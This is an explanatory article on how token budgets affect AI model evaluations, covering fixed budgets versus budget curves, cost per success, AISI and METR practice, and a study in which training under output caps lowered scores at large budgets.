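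When a model makes several attempts, someone or something also has to pick the right one, and a score that counts any correct attempt leaves out this step. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, had five low-cost models write three programs for each of 100 programming problems and then choose one. The models submitted 376 correct programs out of 500, fewer than the 419 they got right with a single attempt. Choosing from the same programs by running the examples in the problem statement gave 453 correct programs. Many of the models' losses came from choices that the software could not use, and keeping the first available program in those cases would have recovered 61.

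### A fixed budget or a curve

AISI chose its 2.5-million-token limit knowing that it understates what models can do. Using the same limit for every model makes results comparable over time. The limit also keeps the tasks hard enough to tell the best models apart.

Cost is another reason. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's cyber runs cost about 10 dollars on average and at most 60. At that average, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about 3,550 dollars per model, but AISI's *Optimal stopping* says that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. It describes a program that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough. In tests on public benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond, where each run is short, the program avoided 57 to 97 per cent of the planned runs.

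A fixed budget is realistic if it matches the limit in the product being tested, and a larger budget does not always change the result. In February, METR (2026) raised Claude Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, and the model's time horizon on software tasks barely changed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also found that performance levelled off past some number of tokens for models from every release period it covered.

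Nobody can know where a score levels off without testing beyond that point. Plotting the score at a series of token budgets shows whether it was still rising when the test ended. This matters most in safety testing. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million, which could take it past a threshold for dangerous capability. As tokens become cheaper, more people can afford the larger budget. The OpenAI researcher Brown likewise argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that single scores obscure trends relevant to safety.

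Evaluators can keep one fixed budget to track the long-term trend and also plot performance against budget for each important new model. To choose the fixed budget, AISI and Irregular suggest looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the budget is too small for most attempts to finish, falls as more attempts finish, and rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for someone buying work, but a tester looking for the most a model can do has to use a larger one.

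To draw a curve with the least compute, testers can run the agent once with a large budget and record when it solved each task, as McFadyen and colleagues did. Such a curve can never fall, because a solved task stays solved. It may also be inaccurate at smaller budgets, since an agent that expects 50 million tokens can plan differently from one that expects 2.5 million. In a July review of ways to measure agents, METR (2026) recommends telling agents their budget, but notes that nobody knows how large this effect is in practice.

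### Training under a fixed output limit

A curve can also be flat because of how the developer trained the model. Developers typically train reasoning models by having them attempt many problems and reinforcing the correct solutions. To save money, they cap the output of each attempt, and an attempt that reaches the cap without an answer gets no reward. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) showed that models can carry this limit over into later use.

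They took three small models that already reasoned well and trained them further under caps of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of AIME problems that one of them, Qwen3.5-4B, solved before and after training with a cap of about 8,000.

| Output cap in the test (thousands of tokens) | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | 22.7 |
| 8 | 9.2 | 50.4 |
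| 16 | 34.2 | 56.5 |
| 32 | 65.4 | 56.5 |
| 64 | 78.8 | 56.5 |

At 8,000 tokens, the trained model scored more than five times as high as the original, but at 64,000 tokens it scored 22 points lower. An evaluator who tested only at 8,000 tokens would miss this reversal. The trained model rarely used the extra tokens. Over three repetitions of the training, its responses at the highest cap averaged about 6,200 tokens, compared with 27,300 for the original model. The same reversal appeared with all three models and in every repetition.

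Training Qwen3.5-4B with a cap of about 4,000 tokens seems to have done more than teach it to stop early. When the researchers removed the trained model's final answer and made it continue reasoning, its AIME score at 64,000 tokens did not improve. Other experiments point to truncation during training as the main cause of the harm at high caps. If the software asked for an answer whenever an attempt reached the cap, the model kept almost all of its ability to use more tokens, but lost the gain at 8,000 tokens. Training on short solutions that had ended naturally did no harm at high caps, whereas training on long solutions cut off at 4,000 tokens lowered the score at 64,000 to 40.4 per cent.

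Shorter reasoning can also be a benefit. On GPQA Diamond, the model trained at 8,000 tokens scored 2.2 points below the original at the highest cap, and its responses were less than half as long. All three models are small, most of the training was on mathematics, and the tests used single responses, so the size of the effect in leading agents is unknown.

The curve may therefore be flat because the task offers nothing more to gain, the software is ending runs early, or the model has learned to stop. A first check is to record how many tokens the model used at each budget. If token use levels off when the score does, the larger budgets have not really been tested. Comparing the model with a version from before its last stage of training would show whether that stage is responsible, but for most commercial models only the developer can do this.

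The cause of the flat curve matters for METR's guidelines, which aim to measure what a model could do after a moderate amount of further training. A developer might make the curve rise again by retraining the model with a higher cap, so a flat curve for the released version is weak evidence about what the same underlying model could achieve.
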